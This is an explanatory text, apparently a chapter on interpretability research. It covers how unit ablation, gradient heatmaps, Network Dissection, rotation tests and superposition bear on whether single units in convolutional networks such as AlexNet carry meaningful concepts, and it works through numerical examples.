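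Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that removing a unit does cause damage, but average accuracy hides it. They worked with AlexNet and ResNet18, including versions trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of places. One conv5 unit in AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall category by 50 points.

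Both results can be correct because overall accuracy is the average over all categories. Suppose that removing one unit lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points in a single category and doesn't affect the others. With 365 equally common categories, overall accuracy falls by 50/365, or about 0.14 points. Suppose that removing a second unit lowers accuracy by one point in every category, so overall accuracy also falls by one point. The second unit is about seven times as important when measured by overall accuracy, but the first is fifty times as important when measured by the worst-affected category. In AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had reported, but reduced accuracy more in the worst-affected category.

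The second measure may matter more to a hospital or a carmaker, because a network could lose its ability to recognize one rare disease and still keep almost all of its overall accuracy.

Looking at the worst-affected category can mislead, because among 365 categories with 200 test images each, one is likely to lose accuracy by chance whatever we remove. Zhou and colleagues therefore also rotated the layer at random, removed single directions from the rotated version and rotated it back. Removing a unit damaged its worst-affected category more than removing a random direction did, both in conv5 of AlexNet and in a late layer of ResNet18. This is some evidence that the unit axes are special in the information they carry as well as in the network's arithmetic. But random directions are a weak comparison, since nobody had selected them for responding to anything.

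How much a network depends on single units also varies with its training. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with dropout, which switched off a random half of the units in conv5 at each training step. Removing any one unit then did much less damage to the network's recognition of single categories. Fewer units also matched a concept that people have a name for. Batch normalization, a common step that rescales activations during training, had an effect in the same direction. Morcos and colleagues found that it made units less selective in their CIFAR-10 network.

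In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained to recognize 365 kinds of places. For each kind of place, they used the training images to find the units whose individual removal reduced accuracy the most, then removed those units together and measured the effect on new images. The four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

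| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The middle column gives accuracy on a balanced test with two possible answers, where guessing would score 50%. After accuracy fell to 53.5%, the network could hardly recognize ski resorts any more. Accuracy on the same kind of test fell to 53.0% on average across all 365 categories when Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units most important to each. These figures are not comparable with those from Zhou and colleagues, who counted a bedroom as correctly identified only if "bedroom" scored higher than all 364 other labels.

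These experiments show that the network relies on small groups of units for particular categories, but not that a unit's label explains its role. The tree unit may matter for ski resorts because of something else it responds to, and ablating it would do the same damage either way.

Ablation can also understate or overstate how much a network uses a unit. If two units carry the same information, removing one may have no effect even though the network uses both. Morcos and colleagues similarly note that a network could withstand dropout by storing copies of the same information in several directions. Ablation can overstate a unit's role by putting a layer into a state that no image would produce, so that the damage partly reflects how later layers respond to an impossible input. For example, if we set A to zero in the three-unit network while the pixels are (9, 2), the score is −9 + 2 = −7,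 although the intact network never gives a negative score. The replacement value matters too. When Morcos and colleagues fixed units at their average activation instead of zero, the network lost more accuracy.

### Why a heatmap does not describe the layers

The heatmaps that doctors see start from the network's output and assign a number to each part of the image. The simplest kind uses the gradient of a category's score S with respect to the pixels, ∂S/∂x, which estimates how much the score would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. For the small network and the pixels (9, 2), the gradient is (2, −2), so a brighter left pixel would raise the score and a brighter right one would lower it by the same amount. Variants multiply the gradient by the pixel values or average it over several versions of the image. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values at every rectifier as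 the gradient is passed back through the network, which usually gives much cleaner pictures.

A heatmap can look clear without showing what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing heatmap methods by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones. They did this to Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, starting with the last layer and working back to the first. If a method shows what the network has learned, its maps should change greatly. Those from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM did, but Guided Backpropagation produced almost the same map of a bird even after they had replaced all the trained weights.

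The maps from two other methods, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, changed numerically because positive and negative values changed places at random, but a person could still make out the bird. The bird stayed visible because both methods multiply by the image. Similarly, multiplying a white digit on a black background by random numbers still leaves a digit on a black background.

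In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained smaller networks to memorize more than 95% of them. Because the shuffled labels were unrelated to the images, the networks could only guess on new digits. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had recognized it.

The failing maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without any training. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance using a network with one filter, a rectifier and a final sum. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for the nearby positions where the rectifier lets the signal through. In a uniform area, these positions are the same around every pixel, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, the positions change, so the edge shows up in the map whatever the weights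 are. They suggest, more cautiously, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

Guided Backpropagation was developed from the projection that Zeiler and Fergus used, so there is reason to be careful with their pictures too. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical study according to which both methods, under certain conditions, mostly recover parts of the input. But Zeiler and Fergus also had an independent check. When they placed a grey square over the region that a projection had highlighted, the unit's activity dropped sharply.

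Researchers still use the randomization test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a vision transformer called HiT, whose maps changed greatly when its weights were randomized. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the weights, but the map can still be a poor account of what the network does with them.

Even a perfect gradient map would not describe the hidden layers. The two versions of the small network always give the same score, so their gradients with respect to the pixels are also the same. No gradient heatmap could therefore show that only one version has a unit for rises in brightness.

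Grad-CAM does use a hidden layer, the last convolutional one. It multiplies each unit's activation map by the average gradient of the score with respect to that unit's activations, then adds up the results. In AlexNet, this would turn the 256 activations at each position of conv5 into a single number. Like PilotNet's averaged maps, the combined map cannot show which units responded, or to what.

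## The single unit as the meaningful part

A researcher who reports which units responded to a photograph, and to what, assumes that single units are worth describing on their own. Bau and colleagues give two possible reasons why many units in trained networks seem to respond to something recognizable. One is that almost every direction in a layer responds to something recognizable, and the units are just the directions people happened to examine. The other is that such directions are unusual, and training aligns them with the units.

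If the first explanation is right, the label "wheel" for one of conv5's 256 units could be accurate, but labeling 256 random directions would produce an equally good list. The claim that single units are the meaningful parts of a network therefore depends on the second explanation being right.

### Random directions that look meaningful

The first explanation had early support. In 2013, researchers often interpreted a unit by collecting the images that activated it most, and Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tried the same procedure on random directions. They took a set of images that the network had not seen in training. For unit i, they picked out the images x with the highest values of

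⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩,

where φ(x) is the layer's activation vector, eᵢ is the axis-aligned direction for that unit, and the brackets stand for projection. This value is simply the unit's activation. They then replaced eᵢ with a random direction v and picked out the images with the highest values of ⟨φ(x), v⟩. All of these were existing images, not synthesized ones.

A random direction combines all the units in a layer. The squared weights add up to one, so in a layer of 256 units a typical weight has a magnitude of about 1/√256 = 1/16, and about half of the weights are negative. One would naturally expect such a mixture to respond to nothing in particular.

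Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated single units with those that scored highest along random directions, which are random weighted combinations of units. In a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, while those for one random direction each had a straight stroke at the top or a round one at the bottom. In AlexNet, the top photographs for random directions also seemed to belong together, much like those for single units. The researchers concluded that the meaning in the higher layers lies in the space of activations as a whole, not in individual units.

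Their evidence was a few rows of pictures that they judged by eye, with no score for how well the images in a row belonged together. A viewer can often find something in common among ten pictures, especially if the description may contain an "or". One of their descriptions of a single unit also contains an "or". They acknowledge that the top images do not explain how a direction behaves on other inputs.

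### Network Dissection step by step

Bau and colleagues replaced judgement by eye with a score. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives a longer account of the method. The method needs images in which people have marked where each concept appears. The researchers combined several existing collections into one, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on the left front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

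The method treats each unit as if its job were to mark the pixels that belong to some concept:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activations at all positions.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge the unit's activation map, 13 by 13 in conv5, to the size of the image, and mark every pixel where it reaches the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled, and divide by the number that are marked, labelled or both.
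5. If the highest of these scores is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector of that concept.

Each unit has its own threshold because the size of a unit's activations is arbitrary, as the rescaling by c showed. The score is called intersection over union, or IoU. If M(x) is the set of marked pixels in image x and L(x) the set of pixels labelled with the concept, then

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|,

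where the bars mean "number of pixels" and the sums run over the images.

Suppose two small photographs contain wheels. In the first, the unit marks 20 pixels, people labelled 30 as "wheel", and 15 are in both sets, so the union contains 20 + 30 − 15 = 35. In the second, the unit marks 10 pixels, 20 are labelled, and only one is in both sets, so the union contains 29. The score is (15 + 1)/(35 + 29) = 16/64 = 0.25. That would be a very good result, since the highest scores that Zhou and colleagues mention include just over 0.25 for bus and airplane detectors in ResNet and DenseNet.

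The threshold of 0.04 is much lower. If the marked area and the labelled area are equally large, a unit passes when about 8% of each overlaps the other. This is still well above chance, because two unrelated areas that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would score only about 0.0025. But every unit has 1,197 chances to match, so some matches could be luck. Zhou and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

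The researchers also had people check the labels. For AlexNet trained to recognize 205 kinds of places, they selected the units for which raters had accepted a description written by a person. They then showed raters the 15 image patches that activated each unit most and asked whether a given phrase described most of them.

| Layer | Units with an accepted description | Human phrase approved | Network Dissection label approved |
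|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

People accept a description for three quarters of the units in conv5, which is strong evidence against the idea that hidden units are generally meaningless. Of those 194 units, 114 respond to objects. In the first layer, two do, and most respond to colours. The automatic labels are less reliable, since even in conv5 raters rejected 29% of those given to units that people had been able to describe.

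The task a network learns also affects what its units detect. Zhou and colleagues examined an AlexNet trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures. Its inputs had no colour, and almost none of its units detected colours.

### Rotating the layer

None of this rules out the first explanation, because random directions might match concepts just as often as single units do. To test this, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation Q to the 256-dimensional space of conv5 in the AlexNet trained on places, with every rotation equally likely. They then scored the 256 new perpendicular directions the same way they had scored the units.

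The rotated directions matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the units did. When the researchers rotated the layer in steps, the number of concepts fell gradually as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times each on two AlexNets, one trained on 365 kinds of places and one on ImageNet, and the number of concepts fell in both. These results contradict the first explanation. They also count against luck as the reason the units matched concepts, because the rotated directions were compared with the same 1,197 concepts and mostly failed to match them.

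The rotation removes no information, because if r is the rotated activation vector and g is the rest of the network, then g(Qᵀr) gives the original outputs. In the three-unit example, the rotation turned (4, 0, 3) into (5, 0, 0). Suppose a unit in the next layer has weights 1, 2 and 3, so it receives 4 + 0 + 9 = 13. If we rotate its weights in the same way, they become 2.6, 2 and 1.8, and the unit still receives 2.6 × 5 + 0 + 0 = 13.

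The algebra proves that suitable weights exist for the later layers, but not that training would find them. Zhou and colleagues tested whether it would, using the AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of places, which was 50.3% accurate. They froze the network up to the pooling after conv5, gave the last three layers new random weights, and retrained those layers. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original pooled activations and 51.7% with rotated ones. The later layers could learn almost equally well from either version, although the rotated one was much harder for people to interpret.

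### Why the top images misled

Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the images with the highest projections, whereas the overlap score covers everything above the threshold, so a direction can do well on the first test and badly on the second.

Suppose a layer has two units, one for dogs and one for wheels, and a collection has ten patches of each. Five dogs activate the dog unit at 10 and the other five at 7. The wheels activate the wheel unit in the same way, and each patch leaves the other unit at 0. The direction (0.6, 0.8) weights the dog unit by 0.6 and the wheel unit by 0.8, so the projection is 8 for the strong wheels, 6 for the strong dogs, 5.6 for the weak wheels and 4.2 for the weak dogs. Someone looking at the top five patches sees only wheels and concludes that the direction represents wheels. But the top ten contain five wheels and five dogs. They share 5 patches with the set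 of all ten wheels, out of 15 distinct patches in the two sets, so the overlap with "wheel" is 5/15, or about 0.33. The wheel unit's own top ten are all wheels, and its overlap is 1.

Zhou and colleagues compared the best single unit for a concept with the best direction from a random rotation. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for the random direction looked highly consistent, even though the direction overlapped less with the labelled pixels across the whole collection than the unit did. Szegedy and colleagues may well have seen real consistency in their pictures, but the pictures could not support their conclusion that units are no better than random directions.

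The overlap score has a milder form of the same weakness, because it ignores the lower 99.5% of a unit's activations. Zhou and colleagues describe two units that respond to paintings and horses at the strict threshold, but "brown" is the best label for both at a looser one. If the horse unit also sends a weaker signal to the next layer for brown things, "horse" is an incomplete description of what that layer receives.

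### Limits of the rotation test

Random directions are a weak baseline for judging single units. In 256 dimensions, a random direction is typically about 86 degrees from any fixed one. If AlexNet represented "wheel" along a direction that mixes four units, a random rotation would almost never include a direction close to it, so the test would miss it. Single units could therefore match concepts better than random directions do, even if every concept had a better match in some combination of units.

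In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) measured how well the axes of 12 language models matched the units of another model, recordings from human brains, or known features of language. In the comparison with other models, the average correlation was 0.27 for the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small difference that appeared in every pair. The researchers then searched for the best possible rotation, which did much better than the models' own axes. Testing only random rotations would have shown that the axes were special, but not how far they were from the best ones.

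These figures do not carry over to convolutional networks, where De Varda and colleagues note that the units come much closer to the best rotation. But that comparison measured agreement with other networks and with brains, not with named concepts. For named concepts, the natural alternatives to single units are directions that researchers have chosen to match those concepts.

The list of concepts also limits the test. Broden's labels are English words, so a unit that responds to the corner of a room counts as a failure because no label covers it. A unit for one kind of chair leg can also fail, since it overlaps with only a small part of everything labelled "chair". Even a perfect detector can score below the threshold if its concept is too common. A unit marks roughly 0.5% of the area, so if the concept fills 20% of the area, the highest possible score is 0.005/0.2 = 0.025. The method's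 label also sometimes differed from the raters' descriptions. For one conv4 unit, people wrote "horizontal lines", while the method's label was "crosswalk".

The experiment tested units and rotated directions against the same list, so the list does not obviously make the comparison unfair. But the result shows only that units match things with English names much more often than random directions do. A rotated direction that matches nothing in Broden could still respond consistently to something that has no name. Because the method keeps only the best label for each unit, it also cannot identify units that respond to several unrelated things.

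How well individual units match concepts also depends on training. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization to every convolutional layer of AlexNet, accuracy at classifying 205 kinds of places rose from about 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of concepts with a detector fell sharply. They attribute this to batch normalization making it easier for the layer to rotate its features during training, which leaves them less aligned with individual units.

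They did not test this intuition, and there is some reason to doubt it. Batch normalization rescales each unit separately, so it does not itself mix the units. ResNet and DenseNet both use it and had detectors for more concepts than AlexNet, though they also have many more units in their last convolutional layer. Whatever the cause, two versions of AlexNet with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how many of their units people can name.

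### How the rectifier could favour the axes

In the retraining experiment, the rotation came after the rectifier and just before a weighted sum that could undo it. A rotation before the rectifier can destroy information.

In the two-pixel network with units A and B, the sums before the rectifier are x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. For the pixels (9, 2), they are 7 and −7, and the rectifier turns them into (7, 0). If we rotate this result by 45 degrees, we get about (4.9, −4.9), and a later layer can rotate it back. But if we rotate the sums before applying the rectifier, (7, −7) becomes (0, −9.9), and the rectifier turns that into (0, 0). The pixels (9, 8) and any other drop in brightness also give (0, 0), as does no change, so later layers receive the same input in all these cases.

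Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tried this on a small convolutional network that was 92% accurate on CIFAR-10. They applied a random rotation to the first layer's sums before the rectifier, froze that layer, and retrained all the others. They then did the same to the second layer, and so on. Despite the retraining, the error rose about as much as it did when they gave the same layers random weights and never trained them. Rotating one layer at a time also raised the error significantly, especially in the deeper layers.

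This experiment shows that the network's arithmetic depends on the axes, but not that features people can recognize lie along them. That requires a further argument, based on what a rectifier can remove. Suppose that two units each receive 5 when there is a wheel, that the first also receives 4 for dogs, and that the second also receives 4 for clocks. The network could represent "wheel" by adding the two units' outputs. Each unit would need a bias of −4 to output nothing for dogs and clocks, which would leave only 1 + 1 = 2 for wheels. A single unit that received the combined input would get 10 for wheels and 4 for dogs or clocks, so a bias of −4 would leave 6 for wheels and nothing for the others. A feature with its own unit has its own rectifier, which can remove weak, misleading signals while keeping most of the strong one.

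Training could favour axis-aligned features because they help to reduce the loss. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, report an experiment that fits this idea. They trained 180 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, 100 of them AlexNets. To the usual loss they added a term that rewarded agreement with the axes of a reference network in half of the networks and penalized it in the other half. For every layer, the networks that agreed with the reference were significantly more accurate, and the difference grew with depth.

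The experiment is consistent with the argument about the rectifier but does not isolate the rectifier's effect, for two reasons. First, the measure of agreement depends on what a layer represents as a whole as well as on its axes, so the penalty may have pushed networks away from useful information as well as useful axes. Second, the conference abstract gives no result for networks trained without either term, so the gap may come from harm done by the penalty.

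### Whether other networks learn the same units

If training favours particular axes, networks that start from different random weights might end up with similar units, though in a different order. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks based on AlexNet that differed only in their starting weights. All four had accuracies of 58.6% to 58.9% on ImageNet. For each unit in one network, the researchers looked in the same layer of another network for the unit with the most similar activations. They measured similarity by correlation, which doesn't depend on the scale of the activations. It is 1 if two units always rise and fall together and 0 if their activations have no linear relation.

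Some units had nearly perfect counterparts, but 17% of units in conv1, 37% in conv2, 63% in conv3, 92% in conv4 and 75% in conv5 had no match with a correlation above 0.5. That threshold is undemanding, because at a correlation of 0.5 one unit accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other.

A unit without a counterpart could still correspond to a combination of units in the other network. Li and colleagues tested this by predicting each unit's activation from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. Good predictions needed an average of 4.7 units in conv1 and 2.5 in conv2. The researchers concluded that in these two layers, some features have their own unit and others are spread over a few units. The predictions for conv3 to conv5 were poor even without the penalty, for reasons the researchers did not fully understand.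 The experiment therefore does not show whether the unmatched units in conv5 are unique to one network or correspond to a combination of units in the other.

This result is compatible with the finding that people can describe three quarters of the units in conv5. Two networks can each have a unit for wheels that passes the overlap test, even if the two units respond to different wheels and have a low correlation. Zhou and colleagues found that AlexNets trained from different starting weights had similar numbers of detectors, but these need not be the same detectors.

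Li and colleagues did not compare the units with rotated directions, so their figures cannot show whether the units match better than random directions would. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. The test matches each unit in one system with the most similar unit in another, checks the match on new inputs, and repeats the procedure after rotating one system. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation would make no difference. Khosla and colleagues found that the axes were consistent between networks with different architectures and training goals, and between networks and the brain.

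The agreement with brains is striking because it cannot come from something only the networks share, such as how their weights are initialized. But "consistent" here means only that the original axes match better than rotated ones, not that each unit has a counterpart.

Brown and colleagues trained pairs of ResNets on CIFAR-10 and paired up their units as well as possible. The average agreement between paired units stayed nearly constant, and well short of a perfect match, as they made the networks up to 32 times as wide. For all but the narrowest networks, agreement was lower between two trained networks than between two untrained ones. Brown and colleagues conclude that the choice of axes matters but that many different choices work. Their results are compatible with those of Khosla and colleagues, because two networks can share more than chance would produce and still differ in most of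 their units.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the stronger claim that for hard tasks, good performance alone is enough to force networks to agree on the axes. It reasons that a hard task has few good solutions, so networks that solve it must resemble one another. According to de Varda and colleagues, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) have shown that the agreement extends to single units when the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, as ReLU does. If the theory is right, Brown and colleagues may have found only weak agreement because CIFAR-10 is too easy. But Li and colleagues used ImageNet, a harder task, and still could not find good matches for most of the units in AlexNet's deeper layers.

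A unit can also change what it detects when its network learns a new task. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further to recognize places. Only 139 of the 256 units in conv5 kept their labels. One unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls.

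## Why one unit may carry several concepts

Network Dissection gives each unit a single label, for the concept it matches best. But some units, called *polysemantic* units, respond strongly to several unrelated things. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues described a unit in the convolutional network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Labeling this unit "cat" would be accurate for many of its activations, but misleading when it responds to a car.

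*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) notes that many units in the early layers of InceptionV1 clearly correspond to one feature, such as a curve, while such units seem rare in large language models. An explanation of polysemantic units therefore also has to allow for units that represent only one feature.

### Units that only look polysemantic

If the top images for a unit seem to have nothing in common, the unit may still respond to a single feature that the viewer missed, like the grass that Zeiler and Fergus found behind the objects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network may also represent things people have no word for, and that researchers have mostly studied the ones people can name. A unit that responds to a feature without a name would look to a person like a unit that responds to a random mixture.

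A unit can also respond to one concept that has several appearances. In 2016, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune gave the example of a unit for the category "grocery store", which has to respond both to rows of vegetables and to a shop front seen from the street. They sorted the photographs for a unit into groups of similar images and synthesized a separate picture for each group. This method reveals appearances that a single synthesized picture would miss. But it would also produce separate pictures for the cat-and-car unit, so it can't show whether the groups belong to one concept or several.

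Experiments can help to separate these cases. If we suspect a shared feature, we can check whether removing it from the photographs lowers the activation and adding it to unrelated photographs raises it. To distinguish several concepts from several appearances of one, we have to examine how later layers use the activation. They can use a grocery store unit's activation in the same way whichever side of the shop the photograph shows, but they must combine the cat-and-car unit's activation with those of other units to distinguish cats from cars.

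Barez and colleagues include a test of this kind in their definition, which they wrote with language models in mind. They call a unit polysemantic only if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and changing its activation affects the model's behaviour for both. The test can show that a unit matters in two situations, but someone still has to judge whether those situations involve one concept or two. For example, when Zhou and colleagues removed the bed unit from AlexNet, accuracy fell for both youth hostels and bedrooms, but the simplest explanation is that both contain beds.

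### Three features in two dimensions

The most common explanation of polysemantic units is *superposition*, the idea that a layer stores more features than it has units, along directions that are not all perpendicular. The 256-dimensional space of conv5 has only 256 perpendicular directions. If the network benefits from representing 1,000 features there, some of their directions have to overlap, and there are too few units for each feature to have its own.

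The smallest useful example has three features in two dimensions. Let their directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart:

cat = (0.87, 0.5), car = (−0.87, 0.5), tree = (0, −1).

A feature active at strength 1 adds its direction to the activation vector. The next layer recovers a feature by projecting the vector onto that feature's direction and applying a rectifier.

| Active features | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Readings for cat, car, tree | After the rectifier |
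|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Car | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Tree | 0 | −1 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Cat and car | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Someone who studied axis 2 alone would conclude that it is polysemantic, because it responds equally to cats and cars. Axis 1 rises for cats, falls for cars and does not change for trees. Together, the two axes identify each feature perfectly if only one is active. The overlaps produce readings of −0.5 for the absent features, which the rectifier sets to zero.

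The arrangement fails when features are active together. If an image contains a cat and a car, each feature reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are present, the directions cancel out and every reading is zero. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no method of reading could then distinguish an image with all three features from one with none.

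How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If three features are each active independently in 5% of inputs, about 14.3% of inputs contain at least one feature, and 0.7% contain two or three. So features clash in about 5% of the inputs that contain at least one. If each feature is active in half of inputs, that share rises to 57%.

We can compare this with a layer that gives cats and cars an axis each and always reports trees as absent. If p is the probability that a feature is active, its average squared error is p. The overlapping arrangement has a squared error of 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when all three are, so its average is

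3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p²(1 + p).

When each feature is active 5% of the time, sharing gives 0.004, compared with 0.05 for the layer that ignores trees. At 50%, sharing gives 0.56, compared with 0.50. Sharing is better when each feature is active less than about 46% of the time.

A layer with more dimensions has room for many more features. Elhage and colleagues cite a mathematical result that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In 256 dimensions, one random direction typically has a projection of only 1/16 on another, but these small overlaps add up. If ten other features are active along random directions, their combined effect on a reading is typically about √10/16, or 0.2. Superposition therefore needs features that are *sparse*, meaning rarely active, as well as directions that are nearly perpendicular.

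### What small models learn in training

The example shows that superposition can work, but not that training would find it. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a small model that compresses a list of feature strengths x into a shorter list h and then tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and the model uses the same directions to store the features and to read them, as in the example. The bias b can remove small positive overlaps that the rectifier alone would let through. In the artificial data, each feature is absent with a chosen probability and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training reduces

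Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ, the importance of feature i, determines how heavily errors on that feature count.

Without the rectifier, the model never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues explain this with a simplified loss:

Σ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²,

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and the sum on the right runs over all ordered pairs of different features. The sum on the left penalizes features that the model leaves out, and the sum on the right penalizes overlaps. With equal importance, our three directions leave nothing out but overlap in six ordered pairs, which costs 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. Leaving out the tree and making the other two perpendicular costs only 1. The rectifier changes this comparison because it removes negative overlaps at no cost whenever only one feature is active.

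With the rectifier, the result depended on how sparse the features were. In one experiment, the model had two dimensions for five features of different importance.

| Each feature is absent | What the trained model stored |
|---|---|
| Never | The two most important features, on perpendicular directions |
| 80% of the time | The four most important, in two pairs of opposite directions |
| 90% of the time | All five, arranged as a pentagon |

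In larger models, the less important features began to share dimensions first, and the most important ones kept their own dimensions until the features became very sparse. In the cat, car and tree example, the sparser the features are, the less important trees can be and still be worth including. When each feature is active 5% of the time, including trees in the 120-degree arrangement reduces the total loss if errors on trees count for more than about 5% as much as errors on cats and cars. When each is active 20% of the time, errors on trees have to count for at least 27% as much.

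As Elhage and colleagues varied the importance of one extra feature and the sparsity of all the features, the best solution changed abruptly from ignoring the extra feature to either storing it in superposition or giving it its own dimension. They also found that both units that respond to one feature and polysemantic units can form, so superposition could explain why a real network has some of each.

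Features that were always active at the same time tended to get perpendicular directions, while features that were never active at the same time tended to share a dimension, with opposite directions along it. A unit that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars seems to fit this tendency, since the two seldom appear in the same part of a photograph. But one such unit is weak evidence, because most pairs of unrelated things seldom appear together.

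### Why the small models don't settle the matter for AlexNet

Elhage and colleagues say that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They chose the features themselves and made them sparse, unequal in importance and more numerous than the dimensions. They had reasons for these choices; for instance, most positions in a photograph do not contain a curve or a dog's head. But because the experiments start from these conditions, they don't show whether the conditions hold in conv5. Features may be less sparse there, since each position draws on a large part of the photograph, which could easily contain a face, a wheel and some grass.

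The tasks also differ, because the small model has to rebuild every feature, whereas AlexNet only has to choose one of 1,000 labels and can discard whatever does not help. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions show that AlexNet's convolutional layers keep a lot of information about the photograph, but they do not show how many separate features that information represents.

Finally, the main toy model applies its rectifier after decoding the features, so its compressed values can be negative. Activations in conv5 can't be negative because they have already passed through a rectifier. If a feature active on its own produces only zeros and positive numbers, its direction has no negative weights. Two such directions can be at most 90 degrees apart, so the 120-degree arrangement is impossible in conv5.

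A rectified layer can still use superposition with other arrangements. Suppose that a layer has four units and each of six features activates a different pair of them at 0.71, so that each unit responds equally to three features. When one feature is active, its own reading is 1. The four features that share one unit with it read 0.5, and the remaining one reads 0. A bias of −0.5 removes the false readings and leaves 0.5 for the real feature, which the next layer can double. But if two features that share no unit are active together, all four units are active at 0.71, and all six features look fully present. The clashes in this example are worse than those in the small model.

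### Sharing by accident

A unit can become polysemantic even when its layer has at least as many units as features, the case Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied. According to Shi and colleagues, random starting weights can lead one unit to start representing several features, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity can then preserve this overlap. They report that Lecomte and colleagues established this mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

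Suppose that unit 13 starts with slightly larger weights for both cats and cars than any other unit. If training strengthens whichever unit is already ahead, it will strengthen unit 13 for both, even though unit 14 is unused. The two features then share a unit because of the starting weights, not because the layer had too few units.

Such accidents could be common. If 100 features each settled on one of conv5's 256 units at random, each of the 4,950 pairs of features would have a 1 in 256 chance of sharing a unit. We would expect about 19 pairs to do so, even though more than half of the units would be free. Real training differs from this random assignment because sharing a unit can increase the loss, and training may then undo the sharing. But the calculation shows that spare units do not by themselves prevent sharing.

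A unit can also respond to several features because the features lie along perpendicular directions that do not line up with the units. Shi and colleagues give the example of two perpendicular features rotated 45 degrees from the units' axes, so that each unit responds to both. The rotation test is evidence against conv5 as a whole being randomly rotated relative to its units, but some of its features could still lie between the axes.

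### What would tell the explanations apart

Finding polysemantic units doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because all of them predict such units. To establish superposition in conv5, researchers would need to find at least 257 features, each with its own direction, and show that they can read the strength of every one accurately from the 256 activations. They would also have to state how much error they allow and what method of reading they use. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a rectifier can read two sparse features from a single number almost perfectly, while a linear probe cannot explain more than half of the variation in either.

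The 257 features must be able to vary separately, so training 257 successful probes would not be enough to show that a network represents them. If a network represents "dog" and "cat" along two directions, a probe can also read "dog or cat" by adding the two readings, without the network needing a third direction. Elhage and colleagues likewise treat "cat" and "car" as features but "cat plus car" as a mixture, though they say they have no satisfactory definition of a feature.

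If the count came to 256 or fewer, perpendicular directions that lie between the axes would suggest a rotation. If instead some units carried two features while others were nearly inactive, an accident of training would be a more likely explanation than a lack of space.

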